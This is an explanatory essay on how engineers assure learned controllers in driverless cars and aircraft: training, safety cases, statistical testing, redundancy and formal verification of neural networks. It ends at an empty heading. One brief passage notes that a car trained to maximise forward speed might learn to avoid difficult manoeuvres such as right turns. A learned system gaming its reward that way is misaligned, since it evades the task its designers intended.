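# Behavioural assurance of AI-based autonomous systems: what evidence can justify trust in a learned controller

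## What a learned controller is and why its behaviour is hard to assure

An autonomous system is a machine that decides its own course of action, including in situations nobody programmed it for. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and others include autonomous aircraft, vessels and robots. In many of these machines, a learned controller picks the next action. Engineers produce this component, usually a neural network, by training it rather than by writing rules. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the function's outputs score well on a chosen measure.

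Behavioural assurance means showing, with evidence, how an AI-based autonomous system will behave when people depend on it. Much of the difficulty comes from how engineers make the learned controller. One example is a network that steers a car from camera images.

### Learning to steer

One way to train such a network is with examples of human driving. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team at the chip maker NVIDIA mounted three cameras behind a windscreen and recorded video alongside the driver's steering. By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving, mostly from New Jersey, in sun, fog, rain and snow, by day and by night. They kept only the footage in which the driver was staying in a lane, took ten frames from each second, and included extra frames of curves so that the network would not be biased towards driving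 straight. The training software fed the network an image, compared its steering command with the human's, and adjusted about 250,000 parameters to reduce the average squared difference between the two across all the images.

The team wrote no code for lane markings or kerbs because they wanted to avoid a collection of "if, then, else" rules. When they examined the trained network, they found that its early layers picked out the edges of an unpaved road, although they had trained it only to copy a steering angle.

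Attentive drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their footage rarely shows how to get back there, and a network trained only to copy them lets the car drift off the road. The NVIDIA team added images showing the view from a car shifted sideways or turned, each paired with a command that would bring it back within two seconds. Software made many of these images by warping real ones as if everything below the horizon were flat ground, which distorts cars, poles and trees. The team judged that the distortion did little harm to training.

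On a typical drive, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. In simulation, the team had counted each human intervention as six seconds. If interventions on the road took as long, there were about twelve an hour. That performance is remarkable after 72 hours of examples, but it is still far from driverless.

The other way to train the network is to give it a score and let it experiment. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, put a network in charge of a small electric Renault on a 250-metre stretch of private road. From one camera image, the speed and the steering angle, it computed a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took over (or when the car went above 10 km/h). Training looked for the behaviour with the highest expected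 value of

$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where each $R$ is the reward at one time step and $\gamma$, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. A reward ten steps further on counts for about a third as much. The algorithm added random noise to the commands so that the car would try things. A second network, the critic, estimated how much reward would follow from each action, and the algorithm moved the steering network towards the actions that the critic rated highly.

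A car that drove straight needed an intervention every 22.7 metres. After eleven attempts and fifteen minutes of training, the best version drove the whole route without one. Kendall and colleagues also pointed out a flaw in their reward: a network trained on it might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain, because it cannot fail at manoeuvres it never attempts. As the driving improves, interventions also become rarer and provide less training signal.

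### Rules, modules and single networks

A hand-written lane keeper might find the lane markings, measure how far the car is from the centre and steer back in proportion to that distance. An engineer can read such a program and predict what it will do, but it stops working where there are no markings unless somebody has written a rule for that case. The NVIDIA network coped with unmarked roads and car parks without anyone having to specify what the edge of a road looks like there.

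The main benefit of learning is hard to separate from the main problem. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's defence science laboratory, explains that autonomous systems are valuable because they can respond to situations nobody anticipated, and that this ability also makes it hard to give anyone confidence in what they will do.

How far the problem spreads through a vehicle depends on its design. Engineers have traditionally built driving systems from separate modules that perceive the surroundings, predict how other road users will move, plan a path and control the wheels. Some of these modules may be learned and others hand-written. In their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) credit modules with clear objectives and relatively interpretable failures. But the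 interfaces between modules are brittle. Engineers may tune a perception module for a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and the planner may receive a summary that omits something important. An end-to-end system avoids these interfaces because engineers train all of it together for the final driving task. Its drawback, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), is a lack of interpretability. Bojarski and colleagues had already noted that nobody could clearly separate the layers of their network that handle perception from those that handle steering.

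The label "end-to-end" now covers a wide range of systems, though. Guan and colleagues point out that many current end-to-end systems keep intermediate maps, lists of objects and even safety filters, and count as end-to-end only because their makers trained or coupled those parts for the driving task. Engineers can usefully inspect such a map after something has gone wrong, but it is not a rule that they could have checked beforehand.

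Companies disagree about how much this matters, and they have a financial stake in the answer. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, warns that a network going straight from pixels to steering risks "black box failures", and it has added a separate onboard system that monitors every path its driving software proposes. The warning may be right, but Waymo is not a neutral party. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) explains that newer competitors increasingly rely on single end-to-end systems, and that Waymo's head start of more than fifteen years will be worth much less if those systems turn out to be good enough.

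### What assurance is, and the words that go with it

Dstl describes assurance as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument that gives people justified confidence in a system. Engineers call the finished argument a safety case or assurance case. Dstl distinguishes assurance from a guarantee, which promises an outcome, and from insurance, which pays out after something bad has happened. Assurance gives grounds for thinking that the bad event is unlikely. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes safety that is "proven, not just promised", which is more than assurance in Dstl's sense can deliver. Dstl also wants assurers to look for problems by trying to make the system misbehave, and thinks that anyone who finds none probably has not looked hard enough.

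Several other terms recur in any discussion of the evidence:

- A *specification* is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check a system against. "Drive well" is not one. "Stay within one metre of the lane centre" is.
- *Verification* checks the system against its specification, and *validation* checks that it meets the user's real need. A car can pass the first and fail the second if the specification was wrong.
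- The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, traffic) in which the system is meant to work. Dstl's example is that nobody should expect a system designed for American interstates to perform well on British country roads.
- *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a network met in training or testing and those it meets in use.
- A *triggering condition* is a particular circumstance that brings out a hidden weakness, for instance a line of fresh tar that the steering network treats as the edge of the road.

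Distribution shift can come from the outside world, as when a car trained in New Jersey is driven in Norway, or from the controller's own errors. Guan and colleagues describe how a small steering error puts the car somewhere the human drivers rarely went. The network was trained on few examples of such positions, so it makes a larger error, and the errors keep growing until the car leaves its route or collides with something. The shifted images in the NVIDIA training set were meant to stop errors from growing in this way.

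Triggering conditions are easy to miss because training optimises average performance. If the NVIDIA team had kept every frame of their 72 hours of driving at ten frames a second, they would have had about 2.6 million frames. A strange scene lasting one minute would account for 600 of them, or roughly one in 4,300. The network could handle the whole scene badly and its average performance would barely change.

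### The "4+1" principles, applied to a network

Engineers had a fairly settled idea of what safety-critical software needs well before they used neural networks to control vehicles. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, draws on the standards for aircraft, railways, cars and other industries to set out four principles, plus one that applies across them all (hence "4+1"). Conventional software is not inherently safe, and all the failures the paper uses as illustrations come from it. Still, *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, finds gaps that engineers would have to close before AI-based autonomy reached the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. It traces these gaps to causes of uncertainty in the assurance argument, and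 proposes extensions to conventional methods that, in combination, "may go some way" to reducing them. Applying the 4+1 principles to the steering network shows where the uncertainty arises.

**Requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards.** Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients. Some pumps registered one key press as several, so a setting of 10 millilitres an hour could become 100. Once an engineer has spotted this hazard, the requirement takes one sentence. For the steering network, it is just as easy to identify the hazard, which is that the car leaves its lane, and to write a requirement for the car as a whole. But Hawkins and colleagues ask for the specific ways in which the *software* can fail, and nobody can list those for a network. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which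 the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains why. If anyone could state the right output for every possible input, they could probably build the system without AI. Dstl advises concentrating on what the system must never do. I think this only partly solves the problem, because it yields good requirements for the car but leaves the network's own failure modes unlisted.

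**Engineers must preserve the intent of the requirements as they break them down into detail.** In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain and failed to slow down. The spoilers and thrust reversers were intended to work only on the ground. The software worked as specified, but the specification defined "on the ground" as more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side on a wet runway and met neither condition, and two people died.

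A learned component has no such chain of refinements to get wrong or to check. In Adelard's view, the training data becomes the specification. Every choice the NVIDIA team made about their footage, from dropping the turns to the two-second return, was in effect a requirement, though it looked like data preparation. Kendall and colleagues wanted the car to drive, but they specified "go forward until the human takes over", which may not cover right turns. After the Warsaw accident, anyone could read the two conditions and see what was wrong with them, but a network has no line of code to read.

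**The software must satisfy its requirements.** Hawkins and colleagues cite the Mars Polar Lander, which was probably lost because its software shut down the descent engines too early. Its testers had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. Testing is incomplete for any complex software, and the problem is worse for a network, because passing two tests is little evidence that it will handle the cases in between. Adelard describes the output of an AI model as often a "poorly behaved function of the inputs", and Dstl notes that changing an input by an amount too small for a person to see can produce a wrong answer. Adelard concludes that testing alone is very unlikely to give the confidence that safety-critical uses need. The next two sections cover how many kilometres a test fleet would have to drive and what mathematical proof can do instead.

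**Engineers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the requirements did not foresee.** In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth produced false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it. But a restart erased the record of the fault, and when the backup accelerometer also failed, the software started using the broken one again. An engineer could have caught this by asking what a restart does to the fault record. Learned controllers are harder to check this way because training produces many numerical parameters but very few design decisions that engineers can question.

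A learned controller is also harder to repair than ordinary code. An engineer can change a line of ordinary code and review whatever depends on it, but according to Adelard, a change to a network's data or model affects its behaviour on every input, is likely to introduce new errors, and requires repeating all the tests. A supervisor may also mistake correct behaviour for a fault and intervene, because an autonomous system can begin a good plan with a very unconventional move. The problem is not specific to neural networks, since Hawkins and colleagues found that this kind of hazard analysis was already the least discussed part of the software standards.

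**Confidence in software must match how much the software contributes to risk.** The 777's primary flight computer is the only source of control in pitch, roll and yaw, so its makers gave it triple redundancy and backed it with mathematical proofs. By the same logic, a neural network that steers a car on its own needs very strong evidence, but such evidence is harder to get for the network than for any other component.

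Hawkins and colleagues describe a way to reduce what is required of a single component. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, a computerised protection system is backed up by a hard-wired one. Engineers judged that the two would fail independently, so they could require less of the software. A run-time guard applies this idea to a learned controller: a simpler, checkable component monitors the network and overrides it when a safety limit is near. This approach depends on the guard and the network failing independently. Waymo calls its monitoring layer independent, but that layer is itself AI-based, and Dstl advises checking redundant systems for common weaknesses such as shared training data. If two networks learned from the same footage, one unusual scene may make both fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Buyers should ask for evidence of independence before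 almost anything else.

### Four audiences

Dstl ties the amount of assurance needed to risk and exposure, so a fleet of thousands running for years needs far more than a few machines on a short trial. It says that how much is enough is still an open question. The answer also depends on who is asking for the evidence, because different people need it for different decisions.

A procurer, such as a port or a city transport authority, must decide whether to buy a machine for one particular ODD before it has worked on the procurer's site, largely on evidence from the supplier. A user repeatedly decides when to rely on the machine, often within seconds. The fleet's average record is little help to someone wondering whether this car can handle this rain. Adelard points out that a safety driver is only useful if they can recognise unsafe driving and act in time, and Dstl warns against any design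 whose safety needs superhuman effort from its users.

Members of the public decide whether to accept the machine, mostly through politicians, regulators and complaints. Many of them are bystanders, who bear some of the risk and, as Dstl observes, are less likely to see the benefit. An insurer sets a price, and it can do so without understanding much of how the network works, as long as losses are steady and predictable. The danger for an insurer is a fleet in which every car runs the same software, because a single triggering condition could cause the same crash many times.

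## How much failure-free testing a low failure rate requires

The simplest evidence a supplier can offer a procurer or insurer is a driving record without failures. A short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose that failures happen at random, at a constant average rate $r$ per kilometre, and that one failure does not make the next more or less likely. Over a very short distance $d$, the chance of no failure is $1 - rd$. A test of $n$ kilometres contains $n/d$ such stretches, so the chance of getting through all of them is $(1 - rd)^{n/d}$. As $d$ shrinks, this approaches

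$$P(\text{no failure in } n) = e^{-rn}$$

Now let $r$ be the highest failure rate that the buyer will accept. A system exactly that bad has a chance of $e^{-rn}$ of finishing the test clean, and a worse system has a smaller chance. The tester chooses $n$ to make that chance 5%:

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

"95% confidence" here means that a system whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) traces the same formula to ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system misreads its surroundings.

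Burton and colleagues take one collision per 3.85 million km as their benchmark. Multiplying by 3.0, the factor for 95% confidence, gives about 11.5 million km without a collision (they print 11.6 million). A hundred cars covering 500 km a day each would need nearly eight months to drive that far. The required distance falls to 4.3 million km at 67% confidence, the level in ISO 21448's example, and rises to 17.7 million km at 99%.

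A system must also be much safer than the benchmark to be likely to pass. A car with half the benchmark collision rate has only a 22% chance of completing 11.5 million km without a collision, and one with a tenth of the rate has a 74% chance. A 90% chance of passing requires a collision rate about 28 times lower than the benchmark. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a system is worse than human drivers.

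### When a collision does happen

A tester can allow for a collision by planning a longer test. The chance of at most one collision in $n$ kilometres is $e^{-rn}(1 + rn)$, which falls to 5% when $rn$ reaches 4.74. With the same benchmark, the test would need to cover about 18.3 million km, or about 24.2 million km to allow for two collisions.

The tester has to set this number before starting. Suppose the plan was 11.5 million km without a collision, one occurs at 8 million, and the tester carries on to 18.3 million. A system exactly at the limit can now pass with no collisions in 11.5 million km or one in 18.3 million, so its total chance of passing is 7.6%, not 5%. Each further extension raises that chance. Betschinske and colleagues point out that under the standard method a failed test means starting again, possibly after modifying the system.

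A sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised, lets the tester continue after a failure instead of restarting. The tester compares two hypotheses about the failure rate as the data arrive, and stops when the evidence favours one strongly enough. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, this requires less distance than failure-free testing only if the tester accepts a chance of more than about 92% of rejecting a system that meets the lower of the two rates.

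All of these figures also hold only if the test cars encounter the relevant roads, weather and traffic about as often as they will in service. If a tenth of a fleet's future driving will be in snow, 11.5 million km of testing in Arizona provides almost no evidence about that tenth.

### Deaths, and rates too low to test

Collisions are common enough for a large company to test for, but deaths are much rarer. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by the research organisation RAND, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. According to the trade article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*,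 RAND used the binomial distribution, which treats each mile as a separate trial, but for events this rare $3/r$ gives the same number.

Even that would only put an upper limit on the death rate. Estimating the rate itself takes more driving, because the relative error on a count of $k$ random events is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ at 95% confidence. An estimate within 20% of the true rate requires about 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that many deaths would take about 8.8 billion miles.

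RAND started from the record of Google's test fleet, which by 2015 had driven 1.3 million miles and been involved in 11 crashes. An earlier study had found signs that the fleet had fewer property-damage crashes than human drivers, but could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths. The mileage was too low to compare deaths, since human drivers would be expected to have about 0.014 deaths in 1.3 million miles. Google's project later became Waymo, and the section on crash rates covers its much larger record.

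Software engineers had met this problem two decades earlier. Aviation's usual target for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flying hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could establish such a rate. The $3/r$ rule requires three billion failure-free hours, which would take about 340,000 years with one machine or 340 years with a thousand.

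Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Their argument concerns what past operation implies about the future. Suppose that before the test every failure rate seems equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, each rate $r$ keeps a weight proportional to $e^{-rt_0}$, because high rates would probably have produced a failure by then. Averaging the chance of surviving another $t$ hours over those weights gives

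$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another thousand. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing, unless there is some other strong reason to trust it. Littlewood and Strigini considered other kinds of evidence, including proofs and good development practice, and did not think these could make up for so large a shortfall in testing.

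Cars are an easier case than airliners. The American death rate that RAND used comes to about 270 per billion hours at 25 miles an hour, so the target is several hundred times less demanding, and a large fleet can eventually drive enough hours to demonstrate it. But the fleet has to be on the road carrying people before it can do so. For cars, the impossibility arguments therefore apply mainly to what anyone can know before deployment.

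Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that rare events cause problems in perception, prediction and decision-making well before the final test, because a network learns little about situations that its training data hardly contains. Their appendix proves that if uneventful driving contributes nothing on average to a quantity, setting every uneventful sample to zero leaves the expected result unchanged and can only reduce its variance. This suggests concentrating on dangerous situations, which is the idea behind accelerated simulation, covered in a later section. But the tester then has to know which situations are dangerous, and a learned controller may fail under conditions that nobody has thought of.

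### What a software update does to the record

The formula $e^{-rn}$ holds only if the failure rate $r$ is constant over the whole distance $n$. If the supplier installs new software halfway through, each version has its own failure rate, and the first half of the test is evidence about the old version.

If the hundred cars receive an update every month, each version covers about 1.5 million km. A month without a collision then supports a claim of at most one collision per 500,000 km at 95% confidence, which is nearly eight times weaker than the claim the supplier was trying to make. Adding up the months would be reasonable only if the changes were harmless, and Adelard warned that showing this for a retrained network means repeating the tests. Suppliers may well have good reasons to update often, such as fixing faults, but each new version starts with no operating record.

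Developers can reuse some of the old evidence by replaying it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW records sensor data and the true positions of objects during test-track experiments, then feeds the recordings through each new version of the software. Betschinske and colleagues call this common industry practice and accept that it can replace a new road test when only the software has changed and the engineers have validated the replay. Replay stops working when the hardware changes, because a sensor's resolution and mounting position affect what it detects, and the vehicle's vibration can too. Betschinske and colleagues found a 2021 press release claiming that a system could convert old recordings into what new sensors would have detected, but no public explanation of how it worked.

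Replay also suits some parts of the software better than others. Engineers can use a recording to check whether a new perception network detects the same pedestrian, but they cannot fully determine from it how a new planner would have driven. If the new planner had braked earlier, the rest of the recording would no longer match what the car would have seen.

### What Bayesian methods let a tester carry over

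Bayesian statistics lets the tester use earlier evidence to choose a prior, a distribution describing which failure rates are plausible before the new test, and then update it with the new data. If failures occur at a constant rate, a convenient prior is the gamma distribution with two constants, $a$ and $b$. After $k$ failures in $n$ kilometres, the constants become $a + k$ and $b + n$.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, every failure rate is equally plausible before testing, and the required distance is again $3/r$. Keeping $a = 1$ and raising $b$ amounts to claiming that $b$ kilometres have already been driven without a failure. If the previous software version covered 8 million km without a collision, the new version must drive 3.5 million km with full credit for that distance, 7.5 million with half credit, and all 11.5 million with no credit.

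The arithmetic does not determine whether to give full, half or no credit. ISO 21448 allows the use of "knowledge from prior vehicle programmes", but Betschinske and colleagues report that no standardised method exists for turning such knowledge into a prior without adding uncertainty that nobody can reliably measure. They note that small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly. Until such a method exists, they recommend a prior that treats every failure rate as equally plausible.

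Even a prior that sounds neutral can shorten the test. Statisticians often use Jeffreys' prior, here $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, when they want the data to dominate. It puts more weight on rates near zero, which cuts the required distance from 11.5 to about 7.4 million km. This reduction comes from the prior rather than from safer cars, so a buyer who sees the shorter figure should ask which prior produced it.

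Design evidence can enter in the same way. An assessor who has studied the system might be 90% sure that it practically never crashes, and assign the remaining 10% to a car just at the unacceptable limit. After about 2.9 million km without a crash, the assessor's doubt falls to 5%. If the 90% belief were instead in a car with half the benchmark rate, the assessor would need about 5.8 million km, because such a car also crashes and a clean record separates the two possibilities more slowly. Two equally confident assessors can therefore require very different tests because they disagree about how rarely a good car crashes. I would trust an assessment more if it showed several priors and how far the answer moves between them than if it reported a single number.

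The formula from Littlewood and Strigini also gives a cautious way to start a service. After $t_0$ clean kilometres, a further 5% or so of $t_0$ has a 95% chance of being clean. An operator with 8 million clean km could therefore plan for about 400,000 more, review the results, and extend again. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) takes up this kind of reasoning, which supports growth in small steps provided the software stays the same throughout.

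### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers can also reduce the driving required by counting an event more frequent than collisions. With automatic emergency braking, for example, the car may brake for no reason and be hit from behind. Suppose one false braking in ten happens with another vehicle close behind, and one in ten of those ends in a collision. A limit of one such collision per 3.85 million km then allows one false braking per 38,500 km. Testers can check this with about 115,000 km of driving without a false braking, instead of 11.5 million km without a collision.

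The saving comes entirely from the two fractions, so they need their own evidence. Betschinske and colleagues cite a warning by Putze and colleagues that such fractions may depend on the system being tested, because an automated car influences the situations it encounters. If the network tends to brake unnecessarily in dense traffic, the one-in-ten fraction is too low, and the test will pass a car it should fail.

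Extreme value theory goes further and estimates the frequency of collisions from the pattern of near misses. It is the mathematics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. The tester chooses a measure of closeness to a collision, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle, and picks out the occasions on which it passed a threshold. Let $y$ be how far past the threshold an event went. For events extreme enough, and under fairly general conditions, the chance of going further than $y$ is

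$$\left(1 + \xi \frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ describes the spread of the near misses and $\xi$ describes how quickly the worst ones become rarer. The tester estimates both from the data and sets $y$ to the value at which the gap is zero.

Åsljung and colleagues tried this on recordings of ordinary driving. Betschinske and colleagues report that their estimates agreed with traffic statistics and needed far less distance than the standard test. They consider the approach promising, but add that the results depended heavily on the choice of closeness measure and on the method's settings.

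The estimate can be sensitive to $\xi$. If a collision lies $10\sigma$ beyond the threshold and $\xi$ is 0, the formula becomes $e^{-10}$, so about one near miss in 22,000 ends in a collision. If $\xi$ is 0.1, about one in 1,000 does, and if $\xi$ is −0.1, none do. With a hundred near misses, the standard error on $\xi$ is about 0.1, so the same data could fit all three values. Ten thousand near misses would reduce the error to about 0.01, and a fleet can collect near misses sooner than collisions.

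Extreme value theory also assumes that collisions are the extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses, and more data does not help where this assumption is false. The assumption is plausible for a car that follows too closely, because the gaps shrink gradually. But a network that fails to detect a stationary lorry may keep generous gaps for a million kilometres and then hit the lorry at full speed, and its earlier near misses would give no sign of this failure. Extreme value theory is therefore better evidence about failures that develop gradually than about situations the controller fails to recognise, which are the main worry with a learned controller.

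### Redundancy and shared failures

Like the engineers at Sizewell B, BMW relied on redundancy for its first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. Werling and colleagues use a simplified example to explain how redundancy reduces the amount of testing needed, and caution that they chose its numbers for clarity, not realism.

Three channels, which use a camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar, each look for pedestrians. The car brakes if at least two of them detect one, so a single blind channel cannot prevent braking and a single false alarm cannot cause it. In 1,000 representative encounters, the channels miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as the number of misses plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. This avoids concluding that a channel with no misses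 is perfect, and gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the channels fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 0.000011$$

Black-box testing of the car would need about 100,000 failure-free stops to reach the same estimate, roughly 100 times the 1,000 encounters used in the example. In a harder example, where the allowed failure probability is 0.0000005, testing the whole car would take about two million failure-free trials, which Werling and colleagues regard as infeasible on roads or on a test track.

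The full saving in testing depends on the channels failing independently. If three channels each fail with probability 0.001 and their failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail together is about 0.000003. If 1% of each channel's failures instead come from a cause that disables all three (a beta-factor model), that cause adds 0.00001. The total rises to about 0.000013, over three-quarters of it from the shared cause. If the shared part is 10%, the total is about 0.0001, only ten times lower than the failure probability of a single channel.

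The cause can make channels miss together without disabling them. Suppose that 2% of encounters are difficult, perhaps because of heavy rain, and each channel misses 3% of the pedestrians in them. In the other 98%, each channel misses about 0.04%, so its average is still 0.001. Even if the channels fail independently within each group of encounters, the probability that two or more miss the same pedestrian is about 0.00005, some 18 times the figure for full independence. Testers could not detect this increase from each channel's average alone.

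Werling and colleagues give realistic examples of such links. Radar and lidar can both struggle to separate a stationary object from the background. Rain shortens the sensors' detection distance and lengthens the braking distance. In their simulated analysis of a car partly blocking the lane, higher speed went with shorter detection distances in all three channels, and the estimated injury rate was about ten times the budget. They then limited how much faster the car may go than traffic in neighbouring lanes. This is a good use of the method because finding a shared weakness led to a design change.

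They also describe ways to keep the channels independent, including different kinds of sensor, separate training data and checks on the tools that all the channels' developers share. Where they know of a common cause, they split the data by that cause and estimate each part separately. They concede that using different sensors reduces but doesn't eliminate the influence of common factors, and that the beta factor is hard to estimate because the failures are so rare.

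Suppose two channels never missed the same pedestrian in the 1,000 encounters. By the $3/r$ rule, this shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of joint misses is below about 0.003. The lower figure of 0.000011 depends on the independence assumption. Showing by testing alone that the rate is below 0.00001 would take 300,000 encounters, which is the amount of data that redundancy was supposed to avoid. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection in 1993 to critical software made of several separately written versions. Programmers working separately can make the same mistakes, and showing that they have not takes as much testing as the combined system would.

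An engineer can still argue from the design that the channels are independent, as BMW does, and it is useful to explain why radar and cameras fail for different physical reasons. But a buyer should treat this as an argument and ask for data on joint failures as well as the failures of each channel. Betschinske and colleagues add that outsiders usually cannot check for shared weaknesses without access to the system's internals, and that a fully independent second channel is rarely economic for a function as complex as emergency braking.

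## Mathematical proofs about neural networks and about guards around them

A test drive shows how a controller behaved on the inputs it happened to receive, while a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. It establishes that the network's output stays within a stated limit for every input in a stated region, which may contain infinitely many inputs. For the steering network, an engineer might try to prove that no image within a small distance of a given photograph changes the steering angle by more than two degrees. A correct proof does not leave the 5% chance of passing a bad system that remains after 11.5 million clean kilometres. But it can take a lot of computation, and it is useful only if the region and the limit are relevant to safety.

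### A small proof, step by step

Engineers build most of the networks they verify from ReLUs. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and returns zero otherwise. Here is a very small network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(a+b) - \text{ReLU}(a-b)$$

Suppose $a$ lies between 0.5 and 1, $b$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and $y$ must stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. Both $a+b$ and $a-b$ lie between 0.3 and 1.2, and a ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so $y$ lies between 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9 and 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the requirement. No input produces 0.9, because the first ReLU reaches 1.2 only when $a$ is 1, and the second falls to 0.3 only when $a$ is 0.5. Interval arithmetic includes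 such impossible combinations because it bounds $a+b$ and $a-b$ separately, even though both contain the same $a$.

Keeping the formulas as well as their ranges fixes this. Both sums are always positive, so $y = (a+b) - (a-b) = 2b$. This lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so the requirement holds.

A verifier can also use brute force, cutting the range of $a$ into slices and applying interval arithmetic to each one. With slices of width $w$, the bound on $y$ is $0.4 + w$, so five slices of width 0.1 are enough. Proving a limit of 0.41 would take fifty slices. The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Five slices in each of five inputs make 3,125 pieces. Five slices in each of the 3,072 inputs of a 32 by 32 pixel colour image would make a number of pieces more than 2,000 digits long.

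The problem gets harder if $a$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sums now range from −0.2 to 1.2, so each ReLU passes its input on in some places and outputs zero in others. The true range of $y$ is still −0.4 to 0.4, but $y = 2b$ no longer holds everywhere. Verifiers deal with this by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it, which they call a relaxation. For inputs between −0.2 and 1.2, a ReLU never rises above the line joining its two end points, so

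$$y \le \tfrac{6}{7}(a+b+0.2) - \max(0,\, a-b)$$

The right-hand side is largest at $a = b = 0.2$, where it equals about 0.514. That is much tighter than the 1.2 from interval arithmetic, but still slightly above the limit of 0.5.

Checking each case proves this. If both ReLUs pass their inputs on, $y$ is $2b$, which is at most 0.4. If only the first does, then $a$ is at most $b$, so $y = a + b$ is also at most 0.4. If only the second does, $y = b - a$ is between −0.4 and 0. Both can output zero only when $a$ and $b$ are zero, and then $y$ is also zero.

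A network with $n$ undecided ReLUs can have $2^n$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for $n = 300$. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as a major obstacle to verifying larger networks. Current tools therefore combine relaxation with case splitting. They relax every undecided ReLU, split one ReLU or one input range, recompute the bounds, and stop splitting a branch as soon as its bounds prove the requirement. The running time depends mostly on how many splits they need.

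### Proofs about an aircraft collision-avoidance system

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is clear of conflict. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware. Forty-five small neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Testers had already run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no finite number of simulations could rule out a wrong advisory in an untested situation.

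In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and four colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" should stay below a fixed threshold when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft (the network recommends the action with the lowest score). Their algorithm first lets the ReLUs give wrong values, then repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often determined the state of all the others. On eight simpler properties, with a limit of four hours each, the best general-purpose solver finished three, while Reluplex finished all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The team used rounded (floating-point) arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that this left the results without a strict guarantee.

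The full set is now 186 checks, and the original runs took anywhere from seconds to days, with some never finishing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools now settle each check within a limit of 116 seconds. They prove 139 and find counterexamples to the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific encounter, with a distance, angles and speeds, in which the network breaks the property. The networks that researchers most often use to demonstrate verification therefore fail about a quarter of their checks. An engineer can study each counterexample to see whether it would endanger an aircraft.

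### What the 2026 competition proved

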